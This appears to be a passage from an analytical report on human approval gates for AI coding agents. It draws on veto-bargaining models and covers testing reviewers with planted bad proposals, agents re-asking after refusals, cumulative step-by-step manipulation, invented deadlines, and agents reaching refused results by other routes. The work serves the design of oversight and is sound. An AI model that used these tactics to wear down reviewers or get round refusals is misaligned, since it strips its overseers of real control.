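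The uninformative prompts usually showed a command instead of its effect. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In another of the researchers' examples, a build command triggers a malicious component that reads the user's private login key. Showing the exact arguments, which helped reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study, would not help here because the danger is in the code the command runs.

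Among the reported cases where the outcome was known, 40 per cent involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. The reports don't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without damage, and a user who refuses a bad command has little reason to report it.

Zhong and colleagues respond by moving the review later. Their file system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has seen a list of the files the agent added, altered or deleted. It asks for approval in advance only when the agent tries to access sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. The agent can also see the effects of its commands. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded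 as often as before with fewer interruptions. A tired reviewer could still approve the list without reading it, but would have only one list to read instead of dozens of commands.

When an agent must ask in advance, the request can at least show whether the action is reversible. Salerno and colleagues recommend this because practitioners already consider reversibility when they decide. They also recommend separate responses for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who stops an agent from opening a password file may want it to find another way to finish the task or to stop looking for passwords.

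### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Companies can easily measure how often reviewers say yes, but the figure says little about whether a gate works. In the notation of the cost-benefit rule, where q is the share of actions that are bad and f is the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses, the acceptance rate is

(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − d)

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer catches bad actions. If 3 per cent of an agent's proposals are bad, a reviewer who refuses all of those and nothing else accepts 97 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing and clicks "no" at random 3 per cent of the time also accepts 97 per cent, but she lets through 97 per cent of the bad proposals. An acceptance rate of 100 per cent is just as ambiguous. It could come from an agent that proposes only acceptable actions, a reviewer who approves everything or, as in the agenda-setter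 model, a gate that restrains the agent without a single refusal.

When bad actions are rare, the acceptance rate barely changes with how many of them a reviewer catches. If 1 per cent of proposals are bad, a reviewer who catches all of them has an acceptance rate only one percentage point lower than one who catches none, assuming both treat good proposals the same way.

A manager who watches only the acceptance rate can mistake an improvement for a fault. If 1 per cent of proposals are bad, the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured imply that replacing the short description with the ledger would lower acceptance from 91.3 to 85.2 per cent. Of that fall, 5.8 percentage points would come from reviewers wrongly refusing more good actions, and only 0.3 from their catching more bad ones.

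Many users may well click through prompts by reflex. Anthropic takes its 97 per cent acceptance rate as a sign of this, but the study with planted commands is much better evidence.

### Ways to test a gate

The most direct test is to plant bad proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewer refuses. The share she refuses is an estimate of d, and the share of harmless requests she refuses is an estimate of f. If she reads and understands the requests, d will be clearly higher than f, but if she ignores their content, the two will be about equal, however strict or lenient she is. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the gap was 37 percentage points with the short description and 62 with the ledger.

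The planted proposals should be about as rare as real bad ones, since a reviewer who sees one every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Planting so few makes the test slow. Suppose a team answers 2,000 requests a month and the tester plants 20 bad ones. If the team refuses ten of the 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 per cent. After five months, with 50 refusals out of 100, the range would narrow to between 40 and 60 per cent.

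Comparing two screens takes even longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the log and the ledger, a tester would need roughly 450 decisions on bad requests for each screen, even if every decision came from a different person. If one request in a hundred is bad, that means 45,000 requests per screen. A company may therefore have to include bad requests more often while choosing between designs, and then check the chosen design at a realistic frequency.

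The choice of planted actions matters as much as their frequency. A set of only obviously destructive commands would overstate how well reviewers catch a harmful file transfer that looks routine, so the set should also include subtler cases, including cumulative violations. Some should appear late in long sessions, when reviewers are most likely to be tired. Past mistakes are a good source. Anthropic built its collection of 52 real overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Such a collection leaves out the bad actions that nobody noticed, which are the most important for a gate to catch, so the tester also has to invent some.

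The tester must make sure that a planted action can't run if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic did this by changing only the text that testers saw. Reviewers will probably find out about a permanent testing programme and may then read more carefully. That helps while the programme continues, but the measured catch rate will no longer apply if it stops.

Planted proposals measure how often the reviewer catches bad actions. To learn how often the agent proposes them, the principal can have a second person examine a random sample of accepted actions, with the full log and plenty of time. If this person checks 300 and finds nothing wrong, the principal can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of accepted actions are bad. If the reviewer also misses most of the planted proposals, the record is clean because the agent proposes few bad actions, and the gate has added little so far.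 The principal can then remove the gate for minor actions, but she shouldn't count on it to protect her if an attacker takes over the agent.

Neither test measures whether the gate discourages the agent from proposing bad actions. To find out, a developer can run the same tasks twice in an isolated copy of the system, once with the agent expecting review and once with it expecting none, and compare the actions it attempts. If the agent is just as careful when it expects no review, the gate's value comes entirely from the reviewer's refusals.

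Decision times are easier to collect but also easier to misread. A reviewer who approves a 12-step history in one second can't have read it, but one who takes a minute may have been doing something else. Occasionally asking reviewers, after a decision, what the action would have done is more informative. In Hossain and colleagues' study, comprehension rose and the unsafe approval rate fell with each more informative screen, so a few such questions could warn of a problem long before enough planted proposals have accumulated to show it.

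## Handling repeated requests and sequences of actions

After a reviewer refuses a bad request, the agent can usually ask again. Some refusals invite another attempt. When President Obama vetoed H.R. 1777, he promised to sign it if Congress dealt with his concerns, and added, "For now, I must veto the bill." If refusing brings a better offer, a principal has a reason to refuse even proposals she prefers to getting nothing.

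### Asking again after a refusal

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) analyses an agent that keeps making proposals until the principal accepts one. The default stays in place until then, and each round of delay makes agreement worth slightly less to both sides. The agent doesn't know the principal's ideal outcome and can't commit in advance to its later proposals.

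In the main example, the default is 0, the agent wants 100, and the principal wants either 40 or 75. Each side loses one unit for every unit between the outcome and its ideal. An agent that knows the principal's ideal can get 80 from a principal who wants 40 and 100 from one who wants 75. Without knowing the ideal, the agent can get 80 from either principal.

The agent might ask for 100 and come down to 80 if the principal refuses. But a principal who wants 75 can anticipate the reduction. She prefers 80, which is 5 away from her ideal, to 100, which is 25 away, so she too refuses 100 if she doesn't much mind waiting a round. The agent then gets about 80 from either principal.

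The plan would work if the agent could threaten to come down to 50 after a refusal, because 50 and 100 are equally far from 75. But once the principal has refused 100, the agent believes she wants 40 and would accept 80, so it asks for 80. A principal who wants 75 expects this and has reason to refuse 100, since 80 is closer to what she wants.

The agent can do better by starting with the small request, slightly less than 50. A principal who wants 40 accepts, because the next request will be for 100, which she likes less than the default. A principal who wants 75 refuses, because she prefers 100 in the next round to the smaller amount now. Her refusal reveals her ideal, so the agent asks for 100 and has no reason to lower the request. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging.

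If there is an 80 per cent chance that the principal wants 75, leapfrogging gets the agent about 90 on average, compared with 80 from asking for 80 immediately. Leapfrogging does better whenever that chance is above 60 per cent. When the chance is very high, the agent is too tempted to try 100 first. In the equilibrium that Ali and colleagues construct for this case, a principal who wants 75 sometimes accepts 100. If the principal refuses, the agent either leapfrogs or comes down to 80.

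Leapfrogging works on a principal who can find a proposal too small as well as too large. It doesn't work for a seller bargaining over a price, because no buyer turns down a low price in order to pay a higher one later.

### When asking again helps the agent

Ali and colleagues also study a principal whose ideal could lie anywhere in a range. They assume that she has squared losses and never wants more than the agent does, and that the agent's best menu, if it could offer one, would be an unbroken range of options up to its own ideal. If both sides are patient and an equilibrium exists, some equilibrium gives the agent almost as much as that menu would. Committing in advance to a whole sequence of proposals would gain the agent almost nothing more.

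Repeated requests can benefit the principal too. In the earlier example with ideals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can start by requesting 1 and lower the request in small steps until it is close to the principal's ideal and she accepts. On average, both sides gain almost as much as they would from a menu of the whole range, and more than from the agent's best single offer.

In other cases, the result depends on what the principal expects after a refusal. Suppose an ideal of 1 is three times as likely as an ideal of 0, with density ½ + m, and the agent values every extra unit equally. There are then at least two equilibria:

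| What the agent does | Agent's average gain | Principal's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1 and comes down in small steps | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| Offers to drop the matter, then asks for 1 | 0.625 | 0.333 |

In the second equilibrium, the agent first proposes to keep the default permanently. A principal with an ideal below 0.5 accepts, and one who refuses reveals that she prefers 1 to the default. The agent would also get 0.625 by making a single final offer of 1. Being able to ask again therefore makes the agent worse off if the principal expects it to keep lowering its proposals.

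Ali and colleagues interpret these expectations as norms. A company that deploys an AI agent may be able to influence the norm by instructing the agent to respond to a refusal with a smaller request. Reviewers would then have a reason to refuse more often, so the company would also have to consider the drawbacks of the extra rounds.

### Approved steps that change the default

In these models, the first acceptance ends the game, but a software agent's task often continues after an approval. Each approved step changes the state that would remain if the next step were refused.

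Suppose the principal's ideal is 50, the default is 30, and the agent wants as much as possible. In the standard agenda-setter model, the agent can get 70, because 70 is no further from the principal's ideal than the default is. Once 70 is in place, she refuses anything higher. If the agent instead asks for 60 first and she accepts, 60 becomes the new default and she refuses anything above it. The agent therefore ends up with 10 less than if it had asked for 70 at once.

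A single approver never ends up worse off than she started if her preferences stay the same and she foresees what each step will do. If she compares each step with the current situation, she accepts only those that leave her at least as well off as before. She might also look further ahead and accept a temporary loss for a later gain, but she will not choose a path that she expects to leave her worse off, because she could keep the original default by refusing everything.

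Extra steps don't help the agent either, because she would have accepted at the beginning anything she would accept after an improvement. The agent may as well ask for its favourite acceptable outcome immediately.

### Why a group has less protection

A group of approvers can end up with something that every one of them likes less than the original default. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, illustrate the danger with four policies and an agenda setter, here called the agent, who makes every proposal. Three voters with the following preferences produce the pattern of majorities in their example:

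| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | W | X | Y | Z |
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The default is Z, and there are three rounds of voting. In each round, the agent proposes a policy, which becomes the new default if a majority approves it. The default after the third round takes effect. The result is W, even though all three voters prefer Z to W.

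Working backward from the last round explains why. In that round, the agent proposes the policy it likes best among those a majority prefers to the current default. That policy is Y if the default is Z, X if the default is Y, and W if the default is X. In the first round, the agent proposes Y. If the voters accept, X will replace Y in the second round and W will replace X in the third. If they refuse, Y will replace Z in the second and X will replace Y in the third. The first vote therefore decides whether the final policy is W or X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so they approve Y, even though Y is voter 1's least preferred policy.

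No voter can save Z alone. Voter 1 would like to refuse every proposal, but if Z survived until the last round, voters 2 and 3 would still replace it with Y.

This happens because the choice in the example is what Ali, Bernheim and colleagues call manipulable. A choice is manipulable if, for every policy except the agent's favourite, there is another policy that both the agent and a majority strictly prefer. They proved that the agent gets its favourite from every starting default if and only if the choice is manipulable, assuming there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two. The number of rounds must be at least one less than the number of policies. The result holds even if the voters foresee everything and the agent cannot commit to its later proposals.

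The condition fails for a single approver who disagrees with the agent about the best policy, because nothing can improve on her favourite. It also fails when the policies lie along a line, as with the size of a school budget, and the median voter disagrees with the agent. But it almost always holds when policies differ in three or more independent respects and each voter wants the policy closest to her ideal. It also holds whenever the agent can attach payments to its proposals, since it can take from one voter to win over the others. Three rounds are then enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority, but this is no longer guaranteed if one voter has a veto.

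The agent's power also depends on a deadline. With no last round, the agent could get only Y in the example. Voters 2 and 3 would refuse to move from Y to X because they would know the agent would then propose W, which they like less than Y. An agent may therefore gain by inventing a deadline, and Ali, Bernheim and colleagues suggest that it could do this by manufacturing a crisis.

Reviewers who take turns can end up worse off in a similar way, even without a vote. Suppose two reviewers have the preferences of voters 1 and 2, and each considers only the current step. Starting from Z, reviewer 2 approves the change to Y and then the change to X, and reviewer 1 then approves the change to W, which both like less than Z. Sending all the steps of a task to the same reviewer would prevent this.

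A final vote between the finished result and the original default would also stop W, because everyone prefers Z to W. But this works only if the agent can't then start a new series of proposals. If it can, each accepted result becomes the default for the next series, and the agent can reach W one series at a time.

### When a half-finished task is worse than the start

A single approver loses her protection if she accepts a step without noticing that it worsens her default, which is what happens if she refuses the next request. Suppose a company spends 30 on hosting its website and the approver would prefer 50. An agent that wants to spend as much as possible could get 70 approved, because 70 is no further from 50 than 30 is. Instead, it first asks to cancel the existing contract, describing this as preparation for moving the site, and she approves it as routine. A refusal would now leave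 the company with a poor temporary service that she considers as bad as spending only 10. When the agent then asks for 90, she accepts, because 90 is no further from 50 than 10 is.

She would have refused the cancellation if she had foreseen this, since refusing it would have led to 70. By the time she considers the request for 90, accepting it is rational, so she would pass a test of that decision alone.

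This can happen without the agent planning it. Many tasks involve taking something apart before building its replacement, so an agent that asks for each step in the usual order will weaken the reviewer's position halfway through, because stopping becomes more harmful during the task. The result may still follow the user's instructions, whereas in a cumulative authorization failure it breaks them.

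The reviewer can protect herself by approving the whole plan before the first step. She then compares the final amount with the original 30 and will accept at most 70. But plans often change once work begins. If the agent finds halfway through that the new service costs more than expected, she reviews the revised plan with the default already at 10. An approval should therefore state what the agent must do if the plan fails, as well as what it may do if the plan succeeds.

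Requiring reversible steps limits the damage when a plan changes. If the approver can restore the old contract with a loss equal to 2 units of distance from her ideal, stopping leaves her 22 units away from it instead of 40, and the highest outcome she will accept is 72. The order of the steps can also reduce the loss from stopping. An agent that sets up and tests the new service before cancelling the old one keeps the company at 30 or better until the last step.

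The principal can also set the default for the whole task, so that a refusal at any point returns everything to its starting state. Database transactions work in a similar way, with a group of changes taking effect together or not at all. For actions outside the database, someone may have to arrange a fallback in advance, such as an extension of the old hosting contract. If no fallback is possible, the request for the first irreversible step should describe where a refusal at each later step would leave the task.

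### When the principal cannot keep refusing

A principal who knows exactly what she wants may still give in to an agent that is willing to wait. In *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023), the principal announces in each round which projects she will permit, but she cannot commit to what she will permit later. Only the agent knows which projects are possible, and it either carries out a permitted one or stays silent until the next round. Li proved that if the agent is patient enough, the principal permits everything in the first round and the agent takes its favourite project.

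A variant of the earlier software example shows why. A quick patch is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the principal, while a proper repair is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal. There is a 60 per cent chance that both are possible, a 30 per cent chance that only the patch is, and a 10 per cent chance that only the repair is. Each round of delay reduces every payoff by 5 per cent.

If she permits both, the agent chooses the patch whenever it can, and she gets 19 on average. Suppose she permits only repairs in the first round and intends to permit patches in the second. An agent that could do either prefers to wait, because a patch one round later is worth 8.55 to it and a repair now is worth only 7. The delay lowers her average payoff to about 18.6.

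She could hold out longer, but the longer the agent stays silent, the more likely it seems that only the patch is possible or that the agent will never compromise. Eventually, she prefers the certain 10 from permitting the patch. The agent expects this and waits, so she does best to permit the patch from the start.

She would do much better if she could commit to forbidding patches. If she could forbid them permanently, she would get 70. If she could forbid them for exactly five rounds, an agent able to do either a patch or a repair would choose the repair immediately, since a patch after five rounds would be worth slightly less than 7 to it. She would then get about 72.3, close to the 73 she would get if she knew which projects were possible.

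Li's result depends on several conditions:

- The agent must prefer waiting one round for a better project to taking the next best now. In the example, this means that a round of delay costs it less than 22 per cent.
- Each project must have some chance of being the only one possible. Otherwise, the agent's silence might not persuade the principal to give in.
- At least one project must be possible, and every project must be better for both sides than doing nothing.
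- The agent must be unable to carry out a project that she has not permitted.

Every project in the model benefits her, so the result does not mean that she must eventually permit harmful actions. She has no reason to approve something worse than the default, however often the agent asks. She does lose the ability to hold out for something better than an acceptable proposal.

The order of moves may also matter. Li cites a working paper by Mallick and Teoman (2022) in which the agent proposes a project in each round and the principal accepts or refuses it, as at an approval gate. Under some conditions, they found an equilibrium in which the principal does as well as she would with commitment.

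Even limited commitment can help a principal. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) considers a principal who can commit to rejecting every project, but not to choosing a worse project over the best one proposed. She can still use the rule that would be best if the agent could propose only one project. Without any commitment, she gets the agent's favorite project. An automatic ban on quick patches commits her only if nobody can easily lift it when the agent reports that it is stuck.

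### Whether a refusal binds the agent

All these models assume that a refusal leaves the default in place. An AI agent may instead look for another way to finish the task, so Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means in that case. One practitioner they interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits those refusals were meant to set. As in the earlier password file example, a plain refusal does not specify whether the agent may look for another way.

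When the agent can reach a refused result by another route, the reviewer's real default is whatever the agent will do next. Suppose again that her ideal is 50 and that she believes a refusal will leave her at 30. If the agent can get to 80 without her approval, refusing a request for 80 changes nothing, and the agent has full delegation on this decision even if she still sees approval requests. A refusal binds only if the system stops the agent from producing the refused result by any route until she approves it. Li assumes that the agent cannot carry out forbidden projects, and leaves open whether the paper's result would hold if it could.
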